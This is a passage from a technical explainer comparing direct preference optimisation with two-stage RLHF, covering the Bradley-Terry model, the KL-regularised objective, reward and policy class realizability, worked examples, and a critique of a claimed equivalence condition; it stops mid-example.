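# Direct preference optimisation and two-stage RLHF: which performs better when the models cannot represent the truth

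## The two methods and the score used to compare them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both train a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. In two-stage RLHF, developers first fit a separate model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In DPO, they fit the language model directly to the judgements. The DPO objective can be derived from the RLHF objective by assuming, among other steps, that the language model can represent the ideal behaviour exactly, and many people treat the methods as equivalent because of this derivation. Two-stage RLHF assumes instead that the scoring model can represent what people value. Real models may satisfy both assumptions, one or neither, and the better method depends on which assumptions hold.

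### Prompts, responses and comparisons

A prompt $x$ is the text a user sends, and a response $y$ is the text the model returns. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response and generates one by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$ are called the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that picks actions.

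The training data consist of comparisons in which a labeller reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The winner is written $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than answers written by experts. The judgements are also noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and so produced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that their trained labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. A statistical model of such data therefore has to predict the probability that a response wins.

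The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank players and products from pairwise results. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, the true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference in rewards:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

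The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same model on a different scale.

The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities and the same best policy under the RLHF objective, so the absolute level is not needed to find that policy. The derivation of DPO uses this equivalence.

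Both methods estimate rewards from comparisons by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the observed results most probable. Suppose response A beats response B in three of four comparisons. If $p$ is the chance that A wins, those results have probability proportional to $p^3(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.75$. Under Bradley–Terry, a 75% chance corresponds to a reward lead of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. With thousands of prompts and a neural network instead of a single number, developers use the negative log-likelihood as a loss and reduce it by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in many small steps.

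### How two-stage RLHF works

Developers start from a pretrained language model and usually fine-tune it on example answers that people have written. The resulting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays frozen. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for this step, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 unlabelled prompts for reinforcement learning. Their labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons.

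The first stage fits a reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable weights. Developers normally build it from a copy of the language model, replacing the final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

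where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the comparisons. A pair with equal scores contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69. The contribution falls towards zero as the winner's lead grows, and it rises almost in proportion to the margin when the loser has the higher score. This is ordinary logistic regression with the difference between two scores as its input.

In the second stage the reward model stands in for the labellers. A new policy $\pi_\theta$, which starts as a copy of the reference policy, trains on the objective

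$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from the new policy. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the reward must increase to offset a given amount of divergence.

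Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. The reward model was trained on responses typical of the reference policy, and its scores become unreliable on very different text, so the penalty keeps the new policy close to responses it can score reliably. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy that maximised reward alone would give the same high-scoring response to a prompt every time.

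Responses are strings of discrete tokens, so the objective cannot be differentiated through the sampling step. Two-stage RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses, and each response's reward is its score from the reward model minus $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The algorithm then raises the probability of responses whose reward was higher than expected. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, note that in practice this requires training a second model, generating samples repeatedly, and tuning sensitive settings such as $\beta$ and the learning rate.

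The procedure takes a lot of computation, but it searches among the policies that the network can express and never needs a formula for the best policy.

### Deriving DPO from the same objective

DPO begins from the observation that the second stage has a solution on paper. Take any reward function $r$ and look at a single prompt. The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\Big[r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big].$$

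Now define a policy that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$, the partition function, runs over every possible response and makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the definition for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

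$$\beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi = \pi_r$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy. As $\beta$ increases, $\pi_r$ shifts from concentrating on the highest-reward responses to staying close to the reference policy.

This step assumes that every policy is available. The maximum is at $\pi_r$ only if $\pi_r$ is one of the options. Rafailov and colleagues state this assumption in their appendix, where they maximise over "a general non-parametric policy class", and the review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also ties the closed-form solution to optimisation over the whole policy space. Gopalan and colleagues call such a class tabular, meaning that it has a separate adjustable probability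 for every pair of prompt and response. Language models have far too few parameters for that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible twenty-token responses to a single prompt, but even a network with a trillion weights has only $10^{12}$ numbers to adjust. A network may still be able to represent $\pi_r$, but the derivation assumes that it can.

If the policy class does not contain $\pi_r$, the last formula still shows that the best available policy is the one with the smallest divergence from $\pi_r$. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact reinforcement learning within a limited class finds this policy. But the policy generally has no closed form, and DPO's next step relies on one.

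The closed form is of little direct use, because nobody can compute a sum over all responses. DPO runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Apply this to the true reward $r^*$, with optimal policy $\pi^*$, and insert it into the Bradley–Terry model. That model contains only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, and it cancels. Write $\rho^*(x,y)$ for the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the factor by which the optimal policy raises or lowers the probability of response $y$. What remains is

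$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho^*(x,y_1) - \beta\log\rho^*(x,y_2)\big).$$

The chance that a person prefers one response now depends on two policies and on nothing else. The reference policy is known. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, so that the ratio becomes $\rho_\theta = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, apply maximum likelihood to the comparisons, and the result is the DPO loss:

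$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This has the same form as the reward-model loss $\mathcal{L}_R$. The only change is that the implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y),$$

replaces the output of a separate reward model. DPO is thus a form of reward modelling in which the language model itself supplies the scores, through how far it has raised or lowered each response's probability since training began.

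For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with true reward 1 and B with true reward 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = (e+1)/2 \approx 1.86$, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.73. The implicit rewards at this optimum are $\log(0.73/0.5)\approx 0.38$ for A and $\log(0.27/0.5)\approx -0.62$ for B. Both are lower than the true rewards by $\log Z \approx 0.62$, so their difference is still exactly 1, and comparisons depend only on this difference. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 would raise the optimal probability of A to 0.88.

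Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The weight is close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favours the loser, and close to 0 when it strongly favours the winner. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they left this weight out. Training uses a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy generates no text while it trains.

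They also prove that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, every reward function is equivalent to the implicit reward of some policy, so writing rewards in this form loses no generality. This does not resolve the worry about limited models, because the policy could be any conceivable one, and the theorem does not establish that a particular network, with its finite set of weights, can express it.

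### The regularised value

Comparing the policies that the two methods produce requires a common score. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use the RLHF objective itself, with the true reward in place of the learned one:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

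This score is the regularised value $V$, and no policy scores higher than $\pi^*$. For a limited set of policies, the natural benchmark is the best score in the set. A method can fall short of that benchmark by learning a wrong reward or by handling a policy limit badly, and $V$ measures both losses in the same units.

An earlier comparison, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), uses a different measure, the unregularised gap $G(\pi)$. This is the highest expected true reward that any policy could earn minus the expected true reward of $\pi$, with no deduction for divergence. The two-response example, with $\beta=1$, shows how much the two measures can differ.

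| Policy | Probability of A | Expected true reward | KL from reference | Regularised value $V$ | Unregularised gap $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Optimal regularised policy $\pi^*$ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Always answer A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 |

Always answering A has an unregularised gap of zero, but its regularised value is lower than that of the model before training. A method that returns exactly $\pi^*$ still has an unregularised gap of 0.27, because the KL penalty in its objective keeps $\pi^*$ from always answering A. Nika and colleagues isolate this effect by defining $D(\pi)$ as the difference between the unregularised gap and the corresponding gap in regularised value. This term appears in their error bounds for both methods.

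Shi and colleagues give two reasons for preferring $V$. Both methods are designed to maximise it, so neither starts at a disadvantage. It also removes the bias that any method with a KL penalty has under the other measure, even with perfect models and unlimited data.

Someone who cares only about the quality of the answers, however, would want the unregularised gap. The penalty exists partly as a precaution against faulty reward models, and a user who receives an answer has no stake in how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The unregularised gap also shows an asymmetry that Nika and colleagues point to. In two-stage RLHF, one can set $\beta$ to zero in the second stage and so remove the bias, at least in theory. DPO has no such option, because with $\beta=0$ the implicit reward of every response is zero under every policy and the loss is constant.

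$V$ is still the better score for studying what happens when models are too limited. Under $G$, a poor result could come from the choice of $\beta$ or from a failure to represent the truth, and the two would be hard to tell apart. Under $V$, with the same $\beta$ and reference policy for both methods, only failures in the learning itself count. However, values of $V$ at different settings of $\beta$ are not comparable, since each setting defines a different target. $V$ also requires the true reward, which nobody has for real human preferences. Researchers can compute $V$ in theoretical work, or in experiments where they choose the true reward themselves, as Rafailov and colleagues did with a classifier that rated the sentiment of film reviews. Elsewhere they use win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answers.

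### What the models can represent

Every trainable model comes with a set of functions that it can become under some setting of its weights. Three such sets matter here.

The reward class, $\mathcal{F}$, contains every reward function $r_\phi$ that the reward model can express. The policy class, $\Pi$, contains every policy $\pi_\theta$ that the language model can express. The implicit reward class, $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$, contains the implicit rewards of all the policies in $\Pi$:

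$$\mathcal{F}_\Pi = \left\{\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;:\; \pi_\theta\in\Pi\,\right\}.$$

The true reward is realizable if it lies in $\mathcal{F}$, and the optimal policy is realizable if it lies in $\Pi$. A reward class counts as containing the true reward if one of its members differs from it by at most a prompt-dependent constant. A class that leaves out the truth is mis-specified. A reward and its optimal policy determine each other up to that constant, so the optimal policy lies in $\Pi$ exactly when $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$ contains the true reward. Both methods fit a reward to comparisons by maximum likelihood. RLHF fits a reward in $\mathcal{F}$ and then searches $\Pi$ for a good policy, while DPO fits a reward in $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$ and gets its policy directly from the fit.

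For example, a canteen manager might plan lunches from customers' choices between pairs of dishes, rating each dish with a formula that adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each degree of spiciness. Customers like moderate spice best, but the formula can only rate hotter dishes ever higher or ever lower, so it can't rate moderately spicy dishes highest. The reward class, meaning the set of ratings the formula can give, is too small to include the right one, so collecting more choices would not help.

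In the second case, the manager knows the customers' tastes perfectly, but the kitchen has to serve the same menu every day. The customers want soup in cold weather and salad in hot weather, so the best the kitchen can do is a compromise. Here the reward is realizable but the ideal policy is not. A language model is in this position when, for example, its developers can afford to train only a small network or to adjust only some of its layers.

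InstructGPT is the standard example of unequal policy and reward classes. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights) but used reward models of only 6 billion, because this saved a lot of computation and training reward models at the larger size could be unstable. Shi and colleagues cite the pair as a clear disparity in capacity. The disparity suggests but does not prove that the true reward lay outside the reward class, because scoring a finished answer may take less capacity than writing one. In a cross-validation test, the InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of labellers from their own training groups with 72.4% accuracy, almost the rate at which labellers agreed with each other. This hints that the reward models were close to the limit set by such noisy data, but accuracy only measures whether the scores are in the right order,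 and the Bradley–Terry model also needs the differences between them to be right.

The example is now out of date. In 2025, Swamy and colleagues described using a reward model at least as complex as the policy as common practice, often with the same architecture and starting checkpoint. A reward model and a policy of equal size may still have different model classes, because a reward model reads a whole response and outputs one number, while a policy has to distribute probability over the possible next tokens at each step.

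### The four cases

Shi and colleagues begin with exact optimisation, an idealisation in which a method has unlimited comparisons and solves each of its training problems perfectly. This rules out sampling error and incomplete training, so any loss of value comes from what the model classes can represent and how the method handles those limits. Two yes-or-no questions then give four cases.

| | Optimal policy realizable ($\pi^*\in\Pi$) | Optimal policy not realizable ($\pi^*\notin\Pi$) |
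|---|---|---|
| **True reward realizable** ($r^*\in\mathcal{F}$) | Both classes contain the truth | Only the policy class is too small |
| **True reward not realizable** ($r^*\notin\mathcal{F}$) | Only the reward class is too small | Both classes are too small |

Whether $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true reward and whether $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy are independent questions because the reward model and the policy are separate networks. The optimal policy depends on $\beta$ and the reference policy, so changing either can move it into or out of $\Pi$ without affecting whether $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true reward.

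When both classes are too small, the two answers are not enough, because one class may miss the truth by much more than the other. Shi and colleagues therefore compare $\mathcal{F}$ with $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$ directly, again ignoring constant shifts. The two classes may be equal, or either may strictly contain the other. The paper does not consider classes that overlap only in part, although the classes given by two real networks could do so.

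## When the two methods produce the same policy

Under exact optimisation, RLHF and DPO return the same policy if both model classes contain the truth. They also do so if the reward class equals the implicit reward class, even if both methods are wrong.

### When both classes contain the truth

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and a model predicts $q$. Over unlimited comparisons of this pair, the average loss is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest when $q=p$. A model therefore minimises the loss if it predicts the correct probability for every pair, and under Bradley–Terry it can do this only if its differences in reward are correct.

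Suppose $r^*\in\mathcal{F}$ and $\pi^*\in\Pi$. The first stage of RLHF learns $r^*$, up to a constant for each prompt, because no other reward function fits as well. The second stage maximises the regularised value over a class that contains $\pi^*$, so it returns $\pi^*$. In DPO, the implicit reward of $\pi^*$ has the same differences between responses as $r^*$, so $\pi^*$ reaches the lowest possible loss. Any policy with that loss has the same ratios between response probabilities as $\pi^*$, and since probabilities sum to one, it must be $\pi^*$.

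This is the first proposition of Shi and colleagues, who add that the two methods reach $\pi^*$ along different training paths and at different speeds. The argument assumes that the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can produce, which they ensure by drawing both responses in each pair from that policy. The two models don't have to be similar, so the reward class could be far larger than the implicit reward class or have a different architecture.

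### When the two classes are equal

Suppose instead that $\mathcal{F}=\mathcal{F}_\Pi$, ignoring constants, and that the truth may lie outside both. The two methods now minimise the same loss, on the same comparisons, over the same set of functions. If there is only one best fit, RLHF's reward model must equal DPO's implicit reward:

$$r_{\text{RLHF}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x).$$

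In RLHF's second stage, the objective for a single prompt then equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{DPO}})$, as in the derivation of DPO. The maximum is at $\pi=\pi_{\text{DPO}}$, which is in $\Pi$ because DPO chose it from there. Reinforcement learning therefore ends at the same policy as DPO. Shi and colleagues prove this as their sixth proposition.

The canteen's rating formula illustrates the result. Suppose the canteen serves a mild, a medium and a hot dish with spiciness $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and customers value the mild and hot dishes at 1 and the medium dish at 0. The reward class contains only multiples of spiciness, and the policy class contains only policies proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\text{spiciness}}$. The reference policy serves each dish a third of the time. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are also multiples of spiciness, so the two classes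 of rewards are equal. A formula that rates hot above medium must rate mild below medium by the same amount, so the best compromise is to rate all three dishes equally. Both methods therefore return the reference policy. With $\beta=0.1$ its regularised value is 0.67, but another policy in the class serves the hot dish 95% of the time and has a value of 0.86. Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement of three responses in their proofs about unequal classes.

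Swamy and colleagues had already proved a version of this equivalence for finite datasets. Their argument holds even when the comparisons are few or badly chosen, because both methods fit the same data. Their simplest theorem leaves out the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely. A companion theorem restores the reference policy but needs an extra assumption. Its reward class consists of the policies' log-probabilities, $\log\pi$, without division by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for such a reward is proportional to the product $\pi\cdot\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a network that can represent each factor may be unable to represent the product. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume that $\Pi$ contains the policies that would be best if the class were unrestricted, both with and without the reference policy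 in the loss. Shi and colleagues avoid this assumption by including $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the definition of the implicit reward.

Besides equal classes, the proof requires that both methods learn from the same pairs in the same proportions and that each training problem is solved exactly. Developers break the first of these further conditions if they train the reward model on extra data or let DPO collect new pairs during training. Shi and colleagues show that this second variant, online DPO, can outperform both methods. A reinforcement learning run that stops early breaks the exact-solution condition and may end up between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$.

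The best fit must also be unique up to a constant per prompt, and gaps in the data can prevent this. Suppose a prompt has three responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and labellers only ever compare A with B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 3%, 1% and 96%, because A is three times as likely as B in both. A reward model can likewise give C any score. The two methods might then settle on very different policies. To avoid this, a chain of comparisons has to connect every pair of responses. Hong, Zhang and colleagues, in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, also warn that the DPO loss may have several minimisers, only one of which has the required relationship to the true reward. Swamy and colleagues assume uniqueness for simplicity and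 note that their argument otherwise applies to sets of solutions. The two methods then have the same set of best policies, but two training runs could still pick different policies from it.

### Why a shared network does not make the classes equal

The reward model and the policy's implicit reward can belong to different classes of functions even when developers build both models from the same transformer, the standard neural network for language, as they often do. A reward model gives the whole response a single score, while a policy's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the difference between the summed log-probabilities of the response's tokens under the policy and the same sum under the reference policy.

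In a simple example, each response has two tokens, where the first is A or B and the second is 1 or 2. The reference policy gives each of the four responses a probability of 25%, and $\beta=1$. The true reward is $\log 3$ for A1 and zero for the rest. A reward model with a single weight, on the feature "the response is A1", can represent this reward exactly.

The optimal policy makes A1 three times as likely as each other response, so it must start with A two-thirds of the time and choose 1 after A three-quarters of the time. A policy with the same single feature cannot do this, because A1 is not yet present when it chooses the first token. The feature has no effect on that choice, and the policy starts with A half the time. It can still choose 1 after A three-quarters of the time, but this makes A1 three times as likely as A2 and only one and a half times as likely as B1. The true reward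 is therefore in the reward class but outside the implicit reward class, even though the two models have the same feature and the same number of weights.

The difference comes from normalisation. At every step the policy's probabilities must sum to one, so each log-probability includes a correction that depends on the tokens before it. These corrections do not cancel for two responses that begin differently. The canteen example avoids the problem because its policy assigns probabilities to whole dishes in one step. Shi and colleagues likewise contrast linear models of whole responses, where the best weights for the reward model and the policy coincide, with token-by-token linear models, where they differ.

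A large network may be flexible enough to make the difference between the reward and policy classes small. But Swamy and colleagues found that training with an explicit reward model beat ordinary DPO even when both used the same network, starting checkpoint and data, so sharing a network is weak evidence that the two classes are equal.

### Does the optimal policy have to rank responses correctly?

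*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that the two methods are equivalent if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the response it beat. The proofs above do not require this condition, so either they are incomplete or the claim is too strong.

For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, define the log-ratio $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which is positive when the policy favours the winner. Let $\Delta r$ be the true reward of the winner minus that of the loser. The closed form of the optimal policy gives

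$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy favours the losing response strongly enough, $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is negative and the optimal policy also favours that response. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF then have different objectives, because RLHF allows a negative log-ratio while DPO keeps pushing the log-ratio up.

Suppose $\beta=0.5$, the reward difference is 1 and the reference log-ratio is $-5$, so the reference policy is about 148 times as likely to produce the worse response as the better one. The RLHF-optimal log-ratio is $-5+1/0.5=-3$. The optimal policy is therefore still about 20 times as likely to produce the worse response, and the condition fails.

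With unlimited comparisons of the same pair, DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF. People prefer the better response with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. The DPO loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly this probability, which requires $0.5\,(\delta+5)=1$, or $\delta=-3$. Both methods favour the worse response because the KL penalty keeps the policy too close to a starting point that favours it. With any $\beta$ below 0.2, both would favour the better one.

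The example shows that the two methods can be equivalent even when they rank a pair incorrectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge, in a note before their proofs, that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$. Their case for non-equivalence depends on how they treat the labels. To show that the condition is sufficient, they treat $\pi^*$ as the maximum-likelihood fit, which is right when both outcomes appear in their true proportions. To show that it is necessary, they give the pair a single label, raise the winner's probability slightly above its value under $\pi^*$, and find that the DPO loss falls. But with a single label, the loss falls whether or not the condition holds. The table gives the loss at the RLHF-optimal log-ratio and at a log-ratio one unit higher, for the reference policy in the example and for one that favours the better response.

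| Reference log-ratio | RLHF-optimal log-ratio | Change in loss, both outcomes in true proportion | Change in loss, one label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (condition fails) | −3 | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.20 |
| +5 (condition holds) | +7 | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.20 |

$\pi^*$ minimises the DPO loss in both rows with true proportions, but in neither row with one label. The sign of the optimal log-ratio doesn't affect whether $\pi^*$ minimises the loss, so the "if and only if" claim does not hold.

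### What one label per pair changes

Most preference datasets, however, record only one judgement per pair. If A beat B once and nobody judged the pair again, the likeliest explanation of the data is that A always wins, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio grows. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, find that DPO has no finite optimum for a single pair. Adding a suitable penalty, or training the policy to match the outputs of a separate reward model, produces a finite optimum.

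This result shows that DPO can differ from the policy that is optimal for the true reward, but it does not show that DPO differs from RLHF. Yang and colleagues' proof assumes that RLHF uses the true reward, while DPO uses only a label. A reward model trained on the same label would have the same problem, and its training would raise the winner's score without limit. In practice, both methods stop training early and use networks that share weights across prompts. A network trained on many similar pairs with conflicting labels has to compromise between them, which brings it closer to the case with true proportions. The two methods may still stop at different points, so finite data can lead to different policies.

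Yang and colleagues are also right that a falling DPO loss does not show that a policy ranks responses correctly. The loss depends only on how far the log-ratio has moved from its starting value, so it can fall as the log-ratio rises from $-5$ to $-1$, even though the policy favours the loser throughout. The updates also weaken as the log-ratio rises. In this example, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.08 by the time the policy is indifferent, so training can easily stall with the wrong ranking. Yang and colleagues call the region between the reference log-ratio and zero the undesirable solution space, but the RLHF optimum also lies there whenever their condition fails by any margin. They accept this in an appendix, where they call it the best trade-off under RLHF's stated objective and say that engineers can diagnose it by adjusting $\beta$ or improving the reward model.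 DPO users can also lower $\beta$, though they could not see the need to from the loss curve alone.

Wrong rankings are common in practice. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that most leading preference-tuned models of the time ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. Perfectly optimising the DPO or RLHF objective would give much higher accuracy, so the objectives explain only part of the failure. Yang and colleagues estimate that their condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$.

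That estimate should be treated with caution, because a negative log-ratio may reflect length more than quality. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a long response usually has a much lower probability than a short one, however good it is. The average reward correction $\Delta r/\beta$ in the data is only 0.20, which implies a reward difference of 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, the better response would then win just 50.5% of the time. The reward scores are probably on a different scale from the true reward in the theorem. A larger scale would lower the 45.5% figure, but the reduction might be modest because the reference log-ratios have a standard deviation of about 47.

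### Forcing the policy to prefer the winner

Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective equal to a coefficient $\gamma$ times the average log-ratio. In the resulting loss, the winner's implicit reward must exceed the loser's by an extra margin:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta(\delta_{\pi_\theta}-\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})-\gamma\Big[\tfrac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\tfrac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big]\Big).$$

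In the exact derivation, the margin contains the optimal policy's probabilities. These are unknown before training, so Yang and colleagues use the reference policy's probabilities instead. They prove that a large enough $\gamma$ makes the optimal log-ratio positive for every pair in the dataset. Setting $\gamma=0$ recovers DPO.

CPO changes the objective, so it does not restore equivalence with ordinary RLHF. Suppose the pair in the example contains the only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0. The RLHF-optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 4.7% and has a regularised value of 0.02. Raising the probability to 50% would increase the expected reward from 0.05 to 0.5, but would lower the regularised value to $-0.41$. Someone who distrusts the reference policy might accept that trade, but it is a large loss in the regularised value, which both original methods aim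 to maximise.

In Yang and colleagues' main experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, against 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark of answers to user requests, CPO's length-corrected win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. The gap was much larger when they deliberately worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. With 20% of the data used this way, CPO scored 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 17.2%.

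These results suggest that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor, but they offer less support for the theory behind it. The bound on the error from substituting the reference policy requires $\gamma$ to be smaller than $\beta$ times the lowest probability that the reference policy gives to any response in the data. The experiments used $\gamma=0.25$, but a 300-token response has a probability of about $10^{-90}$ even if the model gives every token a 50% chance. The experiments also compared CPO with DPO and its variants, not with two-stage RLHF, so they cannot show whether DPO and RLHF would have produced different policies.

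## When the policy class is too small

In the two-token example, a reward model with a single weight could represent the true reward, but a policy built on the same feature could not represent the optimal policy. Language models may often be in this position. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof from complexity theory that token-by-token models cannot capture every distribution defined by scores for whole responses. When the true reward is realisable but the optimal policy is not, RLHF under exact optimisation still returns the best policy available, while DPO may not.

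### Why RLHF reaches the best available policy

Suppose $r^*\in\mathcal{F}$ and $\pi^*\notin\Pi$. RLHF still learns $r^*$ and then maximises the regularised value over $\Pi$, as it does when both classes contain the truth. DPO also returns a member of $\Pi$, so its value cannot be higher:

$$V(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\;\le\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi)\;=\;V(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\;<\;V(\pi^*).$$

This is the first half of Shi and colleagues' third proposition. The second half is that DPO does strictly worse than RLHF in some environments.

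The same reasoning gives a lower bound for RLHF. The policy class normally contains the reference policy, because training starts there, and the reference policy's KL penalty is zero. The RLHF policy's expected reward must therefore be at least the reference policy's expected reward plus the RLHF policy's own KL penalty. Gopalan and colleagues point out that, for this reason, two-stage RLHF can never lower the average reward, whereas DPO can. The proposition concerns only $V$, however, so DPO could still achieve a higher expected reward than RLHF by moving further from the reference policy.

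### An example with three responses

Shi and colleagues prove the second half with one prompt and three responses. Responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ have true reward $r>0$, and $a_3$ has reward 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy class is log-linear, meaning that a policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\theta^\top\psi(a)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The vector $\psi(a)$ is a fixed list of numbers describing response $a$, and $\theta$ is a list of adjustable weights. In this example, $\psi(a_3)$ is the average of $\psi(a_1)$ and $\psi(a_2)$.

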